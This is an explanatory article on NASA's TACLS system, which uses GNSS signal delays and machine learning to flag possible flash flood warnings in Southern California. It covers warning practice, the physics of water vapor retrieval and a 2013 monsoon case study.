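# TACLS: NASA's machine learning system for flash flood warnings

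## Flash flood warnings and what NASA announced

TACLS, the Transient Artifact and Continuous Learning System, is software that searches measurements of atmospheric moisture for signs of an approaching flash flood. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the Scripps Institution of Oceanography at the University of California, San Diego, and the US National Weather Service developed it. The measurements come from the signals of navigation satellites such as GPS. A machine learning model turns the measurements into a map of places where a flash flood warning may be necessary, and a meteorologist uses the map to decide whether to issue one.

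NASA announced the system on 30 March 2026. It said that the software would soon help forecasters track severe weather and that, in a simulation, it had shown where flash flooding would occur in California during the heavy rains of Christmas week 2025. On 16 June NASA published a second account, which said that the system had captured 93% of the flash flood warnings issued in a set of storms between 2017 and 2023. This percentage is based on warnings rather than floods. The image from the Christmas simulation also uses warnings for comparison, showing the model's probabilities over the areas that the National Weather Service had warned. Both results are hard to interpret without knowing what a warning is and how a forecaster decides to issue one.

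Yehuda Bock, a researcher at Scripps, is the project's lead scientist, and NASA's Earth Science Technology Office funds the work through its Advanced Information Systems Technology program. Bock's co-investigators include Angelyn Moore, Umaa Rebbapragada and Joe Roberts at JPL and Ivory Small, a meteorologist at the National Weather Service. Small compared TACLS to a car's automatic brakes, which engage when the driver hasn't noticed how close the next car is. The comparison slightly overstates what TACLS does, since automatic brakes act on their own and TACLS only draws attention.

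In June, NASA wrote of data from "continuously operating satellite networks". Receivers fixed to the ground collect these data, although the phrase might suggest satellites photographing storms from above. The satellites belong to the Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS), the collective name for GPS and similar constellations, and broadcast radio signals for positioning. Water vapor slightly delays the signals on their way down, and the software uses the delay to calculate how much vapor lies above each receiver. NASA had been clearer in March, when it described three decades of data from ground stations in Southern California. SOPAC, the Scripps center that runs the project's web page, also describes a ground-based observing system. The network can therefore measure moisture only where somebody has installed a receiver.

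### Why a flash flood leaves so little time

The National Weather Service defines a flash flood as a sudden, extreme rush of water over normally dry ground, or a fast rise of a stream past a set flood level, that begins within six hours of its cause. The cause is usually intense rain, but it can also be a dam failure or an ice jam. The interval is often under three hours, according to the National Weather Service's *What is flash flooding?*

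On a large river, rain from a wide area collects slowly, so forecasters can warn of a flood hours or even days before it starts. A flash flood develops faster because it typically forms in a small, steep catchment, the area of land that drains into one stream. *Outrunning flash floods* (Pillosu, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts such catchments at under 500 square kilometres and the time the water needs to gather at minutes to hours. Much of that time passes before anyone knows the rain is heavy enough to cause a flood. The National Weather Service's *What is the difference between a Flood Watch and a Flood Warning* points out that the water can also reach people who have seen no rain, because the storm may be over hills upstream.

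Flash floods killed 209 people in the United States in 2025, more than any other weather hazard, and river floods killed another 21, according to the National Weather Service's *Summary of Natural Hazard Statistics for 2025 in the United States* (2026). The National Weather Service's *Summary of Natural Hazard Statistics for 2024 in the United States* (2025) lists 118 deaths from flash floods and 27 from river floods. Most of the increase came from the flooding of the Texas Hill Country over the July 4 weekend, which killed at least 134 people, according to Axios' *We've had a record number of flash flood warnings this year* (2025). California, where TACLS is to go into service, had eight flood deaths.

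Vehicles account for about half of all flash flood deaths, according to Axios' *How the Texas floods compare to the deadliest floods* (2025). The state-by-state table in the National Weather Service's *2025 Flash Flood / River Flood Fatalities* (2026) shows a similar share outside Texas, with 46 of 86 victims in vehicles, including five of California's eight. With Texas included, the count is 66 of 230, a lower share because so many people there died at campsites and in their homes.

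### How a forecaster comes to issue a warning

The local forecast office, which is responsible for its own group of counties, makes the decision. A forecaster there draws a polygon on a map, with corners set by latitude and longitude, and the warning applies inside it. The polygon need not follow county borders. Under the National Weather Service's *Weather Forecast Office Water Resources Products Specification* (2019), it may enclose part of a county, a river basin or a single valley.

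The same rules allow a warning on any one of several grounds. Somebody may have reported flooding, or a dam may be about to fail. Radar, rain gauges or satellites may indicate rain that could cause a flash flood, or a debris flow on burned land. A hydrologic model, which calculates how rain becomes streamflow, may show flooding on small streams. A broader ground is "local monitoring and prediction tools", which would most naturally cover TACLS.

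The National Weather Service issues a watch when its confidence that the event will occur is 50 to 80%, typically several hours to days ahead, and a warning when its confidence exceeds 80%. An advisory covers flooding that is likely to be a nuisance but not a serious threat. Shortly before Christmas 2025, the agency had a flood watch in effect for all of San Diego County because an atmospheric river was approaching, with the heaviest rain expected on the Wednesday. The watch did not require rain to be falling already. The agency's *Flash Flood Warning* (2025) of 25 August covered only the southeast of the county and was based on radar, which at 3:29 that afternoon showed thunderstorms that had already dropped between 0.75 and 2 inches (19 to 51 mm) of rain.

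Each warning also carries a label for its source. "Observed" means spotters, police or other credible people have confirmed the flooding. "Radar indicated" means the evidence points to a flash flood but nobody has confirmed one. A warning therefore records a forecaster's judgment at the time, and some warned areas never flood. A second label grades the expected damage, and only the two upper grades, "considerable" and "catastrophic", set off alerts on mobile phones. Most warnings carry neither, according to the National Weather Service's *Impact-Based Warnings*. Forecast offices had issued 3,160 flash flood warnings by mid-July 2025, a record for that point in the year.

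The forecaster's tools differ mainly in which part of the process they capture. Numerical weather models simulate the coming hours and days, so they are useful for watches, but they can easily misplace an individual thunderstorm. Radar estimates rain as it falls over a wide area. A rain gauge measures the rain that has reached the ground, but only at one spot. FLASH (Flooded Locations and Simulated Hydrographs) gives the forecaster the flow in the streams, which none of the other tools provides.

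*Real-time Radar-based Flash Flood Forecast System in the U.S* (Gourley, Flamig and colleagues, 2015) describes FLASH's input as radar-based rainfall rates on a grid of one-kilometre cells, updated every two minutes across the contiguous United States. FLASH compares the amount of rain with flash flood guidance, an estimate of how much rain an area can take before it floods, and with how rarely that much rain falls there. It also feeds the rainfall data into three hydrologic models, which calculate how much rain soaks into the ground and how much runs off, then track the runoff downhill from cell to cell.

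Each model run gives the forecaster the highest flow expected in every cell from half an hour before the run to 12 hours after it. NOAA's *Maximum Unit Streamflow*, a training page for forecasters, explains that FLASH divides this flow by the area of the basin that feeds the cell. This makes creeks and rivers comparable. A flow of 50 cubic metres per second is a torrent from a basin of 5 square kilometres, where it comes to 10 per square kilometre, but is not unusual from a basin of 5,000 square kilometres, where it comes to 0.01.

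The National Weather Service has used FLASH since 2016, and forecasters rely on it routinely. Its models produce new results every ten minutes. CIWRO's *FLASH* (2025), a brief from the University of Oklahoma institute that helps develop the system, says it performs twice as well as the older guidance method, though this is the developers' own assessment. Any new tool has to add something to FLASH. *The Flooded Locations And Simulated Hydrographs (FLASH) project* (2017) describes forecasts at every grid point that radar covers, but the models run on rain that radar has already detected, and mountains can block a radar beam. TACLS could add to FLASH by measuring moisture, which gathers before rain falls. Such a measurement could in principle come earlier, and it would not have radar's blind spots.

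### Storms, mountains and burn scars in Southern California

Quite different kinds of storms cause flash floods in Southern California. In *Insights from a 25-year database of post-fire debris flows in California* (2025), Oakley, Cheung and colleagues sorted the storms behind 97 debris-flow events between 2000 and 2024. Their account of the storms also applies to flash floods in general, but the share of events they found for each storm type does not, because a debris flow is a fast slurry of water, soil and rock.

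Atmospheric rivers are long, narrow bands of moist air from the Pacific. They occur mainly from roughly October to May and bring California about 40 to 60% of its annual precipitation on 18 to 54 days a year. The rain covers a broad area and lasts a long time, with short, intense bursts. It falls mostly on the coast and the western slopes of the mountains, and 55% of the debris-flow events in the database happened during an atmospheric river. FOX Weather's *Atmospheric river storm triggers flash flooding in San Diego* reported that more than 70 of the city's roads were still fully or partly under water the morning after a January storm.

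The summer monsoon brings smaller storms. From July to September, surges of moist air travel up from the Gulf of California and the eastern Pacific, mostly along the inland side of the mountains. Hot ground and rising terrain then set off thunderstorms that may soak one canyon and miss the next. *National Weather Service Forecasters Use GPS Precipitable Water Vapor* (2015) stresses that these storms develop quickly and that forecasters have few measurements of the air above the surface.

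Tropical cyclones from the eastern Pacific seldom reach California, but their leftover moisture does, usually between mid-August and mid-October. This moisture tends to curve inland over northern Mexico and can strengthen the monsoon. In September 2025, the remains of Tropical Storm Mario caused flash floods and debris flows at Oak Glen and elsewhere, according to WeatherNation's *Flood Threat Slowing Down for California* (2025).

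Mountains make all of these storms worse. They push moist air upward, which can increase the rate of rainfall, and their slopes carry the water quickly into streams.

Fire strips away vegetation that would slow the water and alters the soil so that the ground absorbs less. Rain can then run off almost instantly, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS). The California Department of Conservation's *Geohazards following wildfire* reports that as little as 0.2 inches (5 mm) of rain in 15 minutes may be enough to cause a flood or debris flow on burned slopes. The land usually needs three to five years to recover. On 9 January 2018, debris flows from the Thomas Fire burn area in Santa Barbara and Ventura counties killed 23 people. Because the same rain can be harmless on one hillside and deadly on the next, forecasters need maps of recent fires as much as current radar. The National Weather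 Service therefore uses separate rainfall thresholds for burned areas.

### From earthquakes to floods

Bock traces the project to research in 2008 on a better way to detect earthquakes using data fusion, which combines measurements from different instruments. GNSS stations suit that purpose because they register small movements of the ground, and they also pick up the delay that water vapor causes. In 2011, Bock began working with Moore at JPL and with forecasters in the San Diego and Oxnard offices to find out whether the approach could help the forecasters track fast-changing weather.

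A four-year NASA-funded project followed in mid-2012. WeatherNation's *GPS Sensor Web Helps Forecasters Warn of Monsoon Flash Floods* reports that the project added 37 stations to the meteorological GPS network in Southern California and that both offices were using the data within a year. At that stage, forecasters read the moisture values themselves. The team turned to machine learning later, when it saw that the technique might also recognize the conditions in which forecasters issue warnings.

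NASA's award for TACLS dates from 4 May 2022. NASA chose 28 of 65 proposals, including TACLS, and awarded them a total of $31 million over two years, an average of about $1.1 million each. In the abstract printed in NASA's *Project Selections for AIST-21* (2022), Bock called the software the "Transient and Artifact Continuous Learning System". In 2026, NASA called it the "Transient Artifact and Continuous Learning System". The older name is more informative because it keeps transients and artifacts separate, and the proposal's aim was to tell them apart. A transient is a short-lived change in the data with a real physical cause, such as a storm, while an artifact is a change that comes from the instrument or the processing.

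The 2022 plan also covered more than flash floods. Bock proposed one test case on slow movements of the Earth's crust around the Pacific, with the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center, and another on water vapor and flash floods, with the forecast offices in Southern California. In its 2026 announcements, NASA presented only the flash flood work. Bock had also proposed a third year, in about 2025, for handing the finished system over to the forecasters. In June 2026 NASA reported that meteorologists were still working to fit the system into their existing ones.

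## How a delayed satellite signal measures water vapor

The use of signal delays to measure water vapor, known as GNSS meteorology, grew out of geodesy, the precise measurement of the Earth's shape and movements. Geodesists wanted to know a receiver's position to within a few millimetres, but the atmosphere slowed the satellite signals and caused errors, so they learned to estimate the delay and subtract it. *GPS Meteorology* (Bevis, Businger and colleagues, 1992) suggested that meteorologists could use these delay estimates to measure water vapor. At the time, most measurements of moisture above the ground came from balloons, which weather services launched only twice a day from a limited number of sites. Microwave radiometers, which detect the faint radiation that vapor emits, worked continuously but produced little useful data in heavy rain. Navigation receivers could collect data continuously,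 even in heavy rain, and other users were already paying for them.

### Why air slows a radio signal

A navigation satellite about 20,000 km above the Earth broadcasts a signal that includes the time it was sent. The receiver records when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get the distance. Radio waves travel slightly more slowly through air than through a vacuum, so the signal arrives late and the satellite appears farther away than it is. Geodesists express the delay as this extra distance. A delay of 2.45 metres, which is normal near sea level, corresponds to about eight billionths of a second.

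The refractive index, n, describes the slowing. It is the speed of a wave in a vacuum divided by its speed in the material. For air, n is so close to 1 that physicists prefer the refractivity, N = 10⁶ × (n − 1), for which Bevis and colleagues give an approximate formula:

N = 77.6 P/T + 373,000 e/T²

P is the air pressure in hectopascals (hPa, equal to millibars), T is the temperature in kelvins, and e is the vapor pressure, the part of the air pressure that water vapor exerts. For air at 1,000 hPa and 15 °C with a vapor pressure of 10 hPa, the first term is about 269 and the second about 45, so each kilometre of this air adds 31 cm to the measured distance. Vapor exerts only 1% of the pressure in this example, but the second term, which comes from vapor alone, makes up 14% of the refractivity.

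Vapor has this outsized effect because its molecules carry a slight positive charge at one end and a slight negative charge at the other. The electric field of a passing radio wave turns the molecules, which slows the wave. Nitrogen and oxygen molecules lack this permanent imbalance. Liquid water adds very little to the delay, so the method still works in the rain.

Air also bends the signal's path. For satellites more than about 15° above the horizon, the detour adds a centimetre at most.

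### How two frequencies remove the ionosphere

Before the signal reaches the part of the atmosphere where weather occurs, it crosses the ionosphere, a region of electrically charged particles between about 50 and 1,000 km up. The ionosphere typically adds about 10 metres to the measured distance of a satellite overhead, and this amount can change tenfold between day and night. Water vapor usually adds between a few centimetres and 35 cm, so the ionospheric delay must be removed before water vapor can be measured.

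GPS satellites broadcast on two frequencies for this reason, 1,575.42 and 1,227.60 MHz. The ionospheric delay is inversely proportional to the square of the frequency, so it is about 1.65 times as large at the lower frequency. The air below the ionosphere delays both signals equally. If the ionosphere adds 10 metres to the distance measured at the higher frequency, it adds 16.5 metres at the lower one, and the two measurements differ by 6.5 metres. The software divides this difference by 0.65 to recover the 10 metres, which it then subtracts. The correction leaves an error of about 3 mm in the overhead delay under normal conditions, according to Bevis and colleagues.

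### From many slanted paths to one delay

A satellite is rarely directly above the station. A modern receiver tracks 12 or more satellites at a time across the sky, and the processing uses every signal that arrives from more than 7° above the horizon. *National Weather Service Forecasters Use GPS Precipitable Water Vapor* (Moore, Small and colleagues, 2015) describes the region these signals cross as an inverted cone with its tip at the antenna.

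The lower the satellite, the more air its signal has to cross. As a rough rule, the delay grows with one over the sine of the elevation angle, the satellite's angle above the horizon. It doubles at 30° and nearly quadruples at 15°, so a station with an overhead delay of 2.45 metres would see more than 9 metres on a signal from 15°. A mapping function refines this rule, which would be exact only for a flat Earth under uniform layers of air. Such a function gives, for each elevation angle, the ratio of the slanted delay to the overhead one:

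slant delay = ZHD × mh(ε) + ZWD × mw(ε)

ε is the elevation angle, and mh and mw are the mapping functions. ZHD is the zenith hydrostatic delay, which the software can calculate from air pressure, and ZWD is the zenith wet delay. The two add up to the zenith total delay. With the mapping functions known, each satellite provides a separate estimate of the same overhead values.

The receiver measures a distance that includes the slant delay as well as errors in its own clock and assumed position. Bock, Fang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Extended Solid Earth Science ESDR System (ES3)*, the technical description of the Scripps and JPL data, how JPL separates these with precise point positioning. Another calculation first determines the satellites' orbits and clock errors from a worldwide network of stations. The software takes these as given and solves for a single station's three coordinates,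 its clock error and the delay in the air above it.

It can tell these apart because each changes the measured distances to the satellites differently. A clock error changes every distance by the same amount. If the antenna sits 1 cm higher than assumed, the distance to a satellite overhead shrinks by 1 cm, but the distance to one 7° above the horizon shrinks by only about 1 mm. The delay in the air is smallest for satellites overhead and largest for those near the horizon. Satellites low in the sky are therefore essential for separating moisture from height, although their signals are the most prone to error from reflections off the ground and nearby objects.

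Most of the precision comes from the carrier wave, the regular wave that carries the satellite's time stamps. Its wavelength is about 19 cm at one frequency and 24 cm at the other, and the receiver can measure a small fraction of a wave. It cannot measure how many whole waves are between it and the satellite, so the software has to find that number too.

JPL does all this with GipsyX, a software package for positioning, navigation, timing and Earth science (Bertiger, Bar-Sever and colleagues, 2020). It estimates one position per station per day but a new wet delay every five minutes. Between updates, it treats the wet delay as a random walk, drifting in small random steps that typically add up to about 3 mm over an hour. The wet delay can change much faster in real weather. In a Pacific storm described by Bevis and colleagues, it was about 28 cm ahead of the front and 8 cm behind it, and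 they estimate that such a front could cross a station in as little as an hour. GipsyX can still estimate a change this large if the signals show it clearly, because that evidence outweighs the 3 mm setting. Raising the setting would blur sudden changes less but let in more noise.

The moisture estimate requires no extra work from the geodesists because, according to NASA's catalog, the delays are "necessarily estimated" when calculating the station positions.

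### Separating the vapor from the rest of the air

The hydrostatic delay makes up more than 90% of the total in most weather, and it is the easy part. Air pressure at the ground is the weight of all the air above, and the hydrostatic delay grows in proportion to the amount of that air, so a barometer reading is nearly all that the calculation needs. The usual formula goes back to work that the geodesist Saastamoinen published in the early 1970s:

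ZHD = 0.0022768 P / (1 − 0.00266 cos 2φ − 0.00028 H)

ZHD is in metres, P is the pressure at the station in hPa, φ is the station's latitude, and H is its height in kilometres above the ellipsoid, a smooth model of the Earth's surface. The denominator corrects for gravity, which is slightly weaker near the equator and at greater heights, so it takes more air there to produce the same pressure. Bevis and colleagues use a slightly larger coefficient, 0.0022779, which changes the result by about a millimetre.

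Some authors call this part the "dry delay". Bevis and colleagues avoid the name because vapor has weight, so it also adds a little to the hydrostatic delay. The formula also assumes that the pressure at each level supports the weight of the air above it. Strong vertical motion upsets this balance, but the resulting error is typically only a few millimetres.

Nobody has found an equally good formula for the wet delay. Water vapor is so unevenly distributed that humidity at the ground doesn't reliably indicate the amount overhead. Geodesists therefore treat the wet delay as an unknown and solve for it along with the station's coordinates, according to an overview by the Global Geodetic Observing System (GGOS).

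For example, a station might be at latitude 33°, roughly that of San Diego, and 0.1 km above the ellipsoid. The pressure is 1,000 hPa, and the software has calculated a zenith total delay of 2.45 metres. Twice the latitude is 66°, whose cosine is 0.407, so the denominator is 1 − 0.00108 − 0.00003, or 0.99889. Dividing 2.2768 by this gives a hydrostatic delay of 2.279 metres. The remaining 0.171 metres is the zenith wet delay.

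### From wet delay to precipitable water

Forecasters are used to thinking in precipitable water, the depth of liquid that all the vapor overhead would form. The conversion is a single multiplication:

precipitable water = Π × ZWD, where Π = 10⁶ / [ρR (k₃/Tm + k₂′)]

ρ is the density of liquid water (1,000 kg per cubic metre) and R is the gas constant of water vapor (461.5 joules per kilogram per kelvin). The constants k₃ and k₂′, about 3,776 K²/Pa and 0.17 K/Pa, come from laboratory measurements of how vapor slows radio waves. Tm is the mean temperature of the air column, weighted towards the levels that hold the most vapor. The factor Π has no unit and is usually between 0.15 and 0.16. Put the other way round, a millimetre of precipitable water produces roughly 6.4 mm of wet delay, which makes the delay a sensitive measure of vapor.

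The delay depends on temperature because heat jostles the water molecules and makes it harder for the radio wave to turn them. A kilogram of vapor therefore delays the signal less in warm air than in cold air, so the same delay implies more vapor on a warm day.

A station has no thermometer in the air above it, so the calculation estimates Tm from the surface temperature, Ts. Bevis and colleagues compared the two in 8,718 balloon profiles from 13 US stations, ranging from Alaska to Florida, and found Tm ≈ 70.2 + 0.72 Ts, with both in kelvins. The estimate is typically within 5 kelvins, an error of less than 2%. A later paper on the conversion, *GPS meteorology* (1994), showed that the percentage error in precipitable water is close to the percentage error in Tm, and that weather models can reduce the error in Tm to below 1%.

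If the surface temperature at the example station is 15 °C (288 K), Tm is about 278 K and the factor is 0.157. The wet delay of 171 mm then corresponds to about 27 mm of precipitable water. The same delay would give 28 mm at 30 °C and 26 mm at 0 °C.

Pressure matters more. According to Bock and colleagues, an error of 1 hPa shifts the precipitable water by 0.35 mm. The effect is small with a barometer at the station, but pressure near sea level falls by about 1 hPa for every 8 metres of height. An uncorrected reading from a site 80 metres lower would therefore put the estimate off by about 3.5 mm.

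During Tropical Storm Hilary on 20 and 21 August 2023, precipitable water at San Diego reached 2.38 inches (60 mm), tying for the second-highest value on record there (Steen, Castellano and colleagues, 2023, *CW3E Event Summary*). With a factor of 0.16, this implies a wet delay of about 38 cm, slightly more than the 35 cm that Bevis and colleagues give as the upper end for humid regions. At the pressure used in the worked example, the total delay would have been about 2.66 metres. Hilary's water vapor was more than double that in the worked example, but the total delay was less than 9% longer, so a small percentage error in the hydrostatic delay can cause a large percentage error in the moisture estimate.

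Bevis and colleagues expected a random error of less than 2 mm plus 2% of the precipitable water, and a constant offset of less than 2 mm. Rocken, Van Hove and Ware tested rapid processing in an early trial, described in *Near real-time GPS sensing of atmospheric water vapor*. They compared four months of satellite estimates with balloon and radiometer measurements and found a typical disagreement of no more than 2 mm, consistent with that expectation. An error of this size hardly matters when distinguishing 27 mm from 60 mm over San Diego, but it could matter to a forecaster watching for a particular threshold.

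The choice of software adds a subtler error. Moore (2015), in *Variation of Ground GPS Integrated Precipitable Water Vapor Estimates*, found discrepancies between NOAA's half-hourly values from one package and JPL's five-minute values from another. The differences varied with the season across several packages and mapping functions. Moore worried that forecasters might mistake these processing effects for weather. A threshold tuned to one set of values may not suit another.

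### Horizontal gradients

So far the calculation has assumed that the air is equally moist in every direction. Near a storm it seldom is. Bevis and colleagues cite differences of 20% between directions as quite common in humid areas, and early GPS processing ignored them. Current software adds a third term to the slant delay:

mg(ε) × (GN cos α + GE sin α)

α is the compass direction of the satellite, measured clockwise from north, GN and GE are the north and east gradients, and mg is another mapping function. Suppose GN is 1 mm and GE is zero. A signal from due north at 15° above the horizon then gains about 14 mm of delay, while a signal from due south at the same height loses 14 mm. The delay of a satellite directly overhead does not change. The software finds the two gradients by looking for such a lopsided pattern among the satellites it tracks.

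Together the gradients form an arrow that generally points from the station towards the moister air. As a band of moist air comes in from the Pacific, the arrow should point west, shrink when the band is overhead, and point east once the band has moved inland. The wet delay alone would rise and fall without showing where the moisture came from.

*Comprehensive Study on the Tropospheric Wet Delay and Horizontal Gradients* (Graffigna, Hernández-Pajares and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the arrows match real differences in water vapor. The researchers calculated gradients every 30 seconds at 160 stations in and around Texas during Hurricane Harvey in August 2017, then compared them with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The arrows closely matched the direction of the change where ERA5 had vapor changing sharply over a short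 distance, but often did not where vapor varied less. The correlation with vapor improved when the researchers kept only gradients above 2 mm.

Small gradients are therefore not very reliable on their own, although some of the mismatch may come from ERA5, whose grid of about 30 km is too coarse to show small features. The gradients also tended to point away from high pressure, so they reflect more than moisture. Harvey was one very large storm over mostly flat land, so the result may not fully apply to a thunderstorm over a Californian ridge.

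Several weather services already feed wet or slant delays into their forecast models, according to GGOS, but the operational use of gradients is still a research question. *Integrating GNSS-Derived Zenith Wet Delay into a Weather Foundation Model Improves Precipitation Forecasting* (2026) reports a gain from adding the delays to an AI forecasting model. TACLS uses both the wet delay and the horizontal gradients at five-minute intervals, according to SOPAC, so it does not need the final conversion to precipitable water.

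### The archive and the live stream

JPL and Scripps keep one of the longest records of these delays. SOPAC's *Troposphere & Integrated Water Vapor* describes zenith total delays every five minutes from about 3,000 stations worldwide, beginning in 1992. Precipitable water is available only for stations with their own pressure and temperature sensors. Anyone can download the files from SOPAC or from CDDIS, NASA's archive for geodetic data. NASA's *Daily 5-minute GNSS Precise Point Positioning Tropospheric Estimates Product* lists an older version that JPL made with GipsyX's predecessor and a newer one made with GipsyX. Scripps runs a separate analysis with different software, but it produces delays only once an hour and gradients every 12 hours, which is too infrequent to follow a thunderstorm.

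NASA says the team trained TACLS on more than 30 years of GNSS data, but only the oldest stations have records that long. Bock (2022), in *GNSS Products at NASA's CDDIS for Disaster Monitoring*, dates the first continuous stations in Southern California to 1991 and 1992, and the region's 250-station network to a project that began in 1999. The earliest data are also of lower quality. In position data from the same processing, Bock and colleagues point to extra scatter between 1992 and 1995, when there were too few tracking stations to determine the satellites' orbits well.

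The archive adds seven days of data once a week. Its values depend on JPL's final orbits, the most precise the laboratory issues, which take 4 to 14 days because some remote stations are slow to send their data. The archive is useful for studying past storms and training a model, but forecasters can't use it for flash flood warnings because the flood would be over before the data arrived.

For live use, a separate stream supplies the delays with a latency of 15 to 30 minutes, according to SOPAC. Processing this fast cannot wait for final orbits, so Rocken and colleagues, for example, used predicted orbits to deliver vapor estimates within 30 minutes. Sending the data takes little of this time, at least at the better-connected stations. Moore and colleagues report that by 2015 about 600 stations in the western United States were transmitting raw measurements with a latency of under a second.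 In the early to mid-1990s, most stations sent their data once a day.

NASA writes that TACLS produces forecasts "in as little as fifteen minutes", which matches the lower end of this latency. The figure describes how fresh the information is, not the lead time, which is the interval between an alert and the flood. A delay of 15 to 30 minutes is still a considerable part of the time available before a flash flood, but balloon data can take longer to arrive. Moore and colleagues note that a sounding from Yuma, Arizona, took about two hours to appear on forecasters' screens, and that launches there were irregular.

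Because the orbits differ, the live values will also not exactly match those that later enter the archive. A model trained on the archive will therefore receive slightly different inputs when it runs on the live stream. The difference may well be too small to matter, but only a test on live data can show whether it is.

### Where the measurement falls short

TACLS doesn't convert the wet delay to precipitable water, so it doesn't need the temperature in that formula, but calculating the wet delay still requires a value for the hydrostatic delay. JPL's processing starts from GPT2w, a model of average conditions for each place and season. If a storm brings the pressure 10 hPa below that average and nobody corrects for it, the calculated hydrostatic delay is 23 mm too large and the wet delay is 23 mm too small. This underestimates precipitable water by about 3.5 mm when forecasters most need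 to see it. A barometer at the station solves the problem, but many stations lack one.

The positions of the stations also limit what the network can observe. Geodesists chose the sites to study earthquakes and the slow movement of the Earth's crust, so the network is densest where they expected the ground to move. After the expansion that began in 2012, stations west of the San Andreas fault were typically 20 to 40 km apart. A summer thunderstorm can fit between stations at that spacing, although an atmospheric river is far too large to do so. The network also stops at the coast, while much of the region's moisture arrives from the Pacific or from the Gulf of California, where observations on the Mexican side have historically been sparse.

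A station's measurement covers more than the air directly above it. A signal arriving from 7° above the horizon is 16 km from the antenna when it passes through the air 2 km up. The wet delay therefore averages the vapor over an area about 30 km wide at that height, although the gradients recover part of the lost detail.

The wet delay also doesn't show how high the moisture is. The same 27 mm could sit mostly in the lowest kilometre or extend much farther up, and the wet delay would be nearly identical. Balloons measure this profile, which is one reason forecasters still launch them. Bevis and colleagues proposed getting it from navigation signals by placing receivers so close together that the signals' slanted paths cross at many heights. The vapor could then be mapped in three dimensions, much as a CT scanner maps a body. Their example was a grid of 25 receivers spaced 1 km apart. The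 stations in Southern California are at least 20 times too far apart for this method.

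## Why high moisture does not always mean a flood

A GNSS station measures how much vapor is overhead, but a flood also depends on what happens to that vapor. Moist air has to rise before its vapor condenses into rain. The rain then has to fall quickly, on ground that cannot absorb it. Any of these steps can fail while the moisture reading stays high, so a warning based on moisture alone could easily be wrong.

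### From vapor to flood

Air cools as it rises, and cool air can hold less vapor than warm air, so lifting turns vapor into cloud and rain. In Southern California, the lift often comes from the mountains. Winds that blow up the slopes meet near the ridge and push the air upward, so summer thunderstorms tend to form there first, according to *National Weather Service Forecasters Use GPS Precipitable Water Vapor*. A low-pressure system high in the atmosphere can also make the air less stable, so air keeps rising once it is pushed upward. When the atmosphere is stable, the lifted air sinks back, and even a very humid day can stay dry.

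Once rain forms, its rate depends partly on how quickly new moist air arrives. A column with 45 mm of precipitable water holds only enough vapor for 45 mm of rain, so a storm must draw in vapor from its surroundings to keep up heavy rain. For atmospheric rivers, meteorologists combine precipitable water with the wind about 1 km up to estimate how much vapor is flowing up a mountain slope. Doubling the wind from 10 to 20 metres per second doubles this flow but may not change the precipitable water at a station. Some rain also evaporates as it falls. The loss is minimal in an atmospheric river but can be large under a desert thunderstorm, where the air near the ground is often dry.

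Whether the rain then causes a flood depends on the ground. Suppose 20 mm falls in an hour on a basin of 5 square kilometres. If the soil can absorb 25 mm an hour, hardly any water runs off. If a fire has reduced that to 5 mm an hour, the other 15 mm runs off, and once the whole basin is draining, the stream carries about 21 cubic metres per second. Rain at this rate can cause a flood on California's burned slopes.

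TACLS observes only the moisture above and around each station, so it has to infer the lift, the rain rate and the state of the ground from the moisture patterns that preceded past warnings. It may partly succeed with the lift, because vapor often builds up where winds converge, and converging air near the ground has to rise. The state of the ground is harder to infer, because a canyon that burned last autumn can have the same wet delay above it as one that did not.

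### The monsoon floods of July 2013

In July 2013, when the expanded GNSS network was new, forecasters in San Diego saw how long high moisture can last before a flood. On 18 July, a low-pressure system high in the atmosphere moved into northern Mexico, and weak southerly winds carried moist air from the Gulf of California to Yuma, Arizona. A balloon launched there that afternoon measured 44 mm of precipitable water, and forecasters in the area consider anything above 35 mm enough for heavy rain. At San Diego, more than 200 km to the west, a balloon measured only 13 mm.

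By 5 a.m. on 19 July, the value at San Diego had nearly doubled to 25 mm, still well below the threshold. The forecasters had no new balloon data from Yuma, where the US Army schedules launches around its own work, so they could not tell from balloons how much moisture lay between the two cities or how close it had come to the mountains.

About 20 GNSS stations within 100 km of the Mexican border filled this gap with new values every half hour. Five stood along the border between Yuma and San Diego, according to WeatherNation. Early on 19 July, precipitable water began to rise faster at Durmid Hill, near the Salton Sea. A few hours later it was higher there than at San Diego or at Glamis, a station about 60 km from Yuma. By 7 a.m., it had reached 45 mm at desert stations near the mountain slopes. An hour later, weather stations at three desert sites reported dew points above 21 °C, which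 indicate very humid air near the ground. A balloon launched from Yuma at 9 a.m. measured 53 mm, but because of the usual delay, the forecasters would not have seen this until around 11.

At 9:15 that evening, the forecasters wrote in their regular weather discussion that the rising GNSS values warranted a flash flood watch for the following afternoon. The next shift issued the watch at 1:34 a.m. on 20 July. Forecasters issued a flash flood warning at 3:43 a.m. on 21 July, and the first report of flooding came 17 minutes later, at 4 a.m. This was more than 26 hours after the watch was issued and well after the afternoon mentioned in the discussion.

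Lift was probably the missing ingredient. On 21 July, a wave in the winds high above the ground crossed Southern California. Moore and colleagues think it probably strengthened the storms. Winds converging near the ridges also lifted the air from below. The resulting floods trapped about 30 drivers on Highway 78. In Riverside County, they carried rocks the size of bowling balls and buried 24 metres of road under a metre of debris. On 22 July, the rain that fell within an hour at Llano, in the Antelope Valley, exceeded the amount expected once in 1,000 years.

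Forty-five hours before the first flood report, moisture near the mountains had already reached 45 mm. If the forecasters had issued a warning when the stations passed 35 mm, it would have been almost two days early. The measurements were much better suited to a watch, which is what the forecasters used them for.

Small, who worked in the San Diego office, credited the GNSS data with leading to the watch. Small's opinion is well informed, but Small was also a co-author of the study, and nobody can know what the forecasters would have done without the data. Moore and colleagues report a similar benefit in several events during the 2014 monsoon season, when floods stranded hikers and killed one person. These examples all ended in flooding, so they cannot show how often moisture rises in the same way without a flood.

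### Timing the arrival of atmospheric rivers

Moisture is a better guide to rain in winter, because the mountains lift the air whenever an atmospheric river blows against them. Forecasters then mainly need to know when the moist band will arrive and how fast it is moving.

In *Dynamic Mapping of the Movement of Landfalling Atmospheric Rivers Over Southern California* (2019), Wang, Wang and colleagues, including Bock, measured this for three atmospheric rivers that came ashore in January 2017. They used frequent readings from across the dense network to draw isochrones, lines that connect the places the moist band reached at the same time. The spacing of the lines gives the band's speed. If two lines drawn for times an hour apart are 30 km apart on the map, the band is moving at 30 km per hour.

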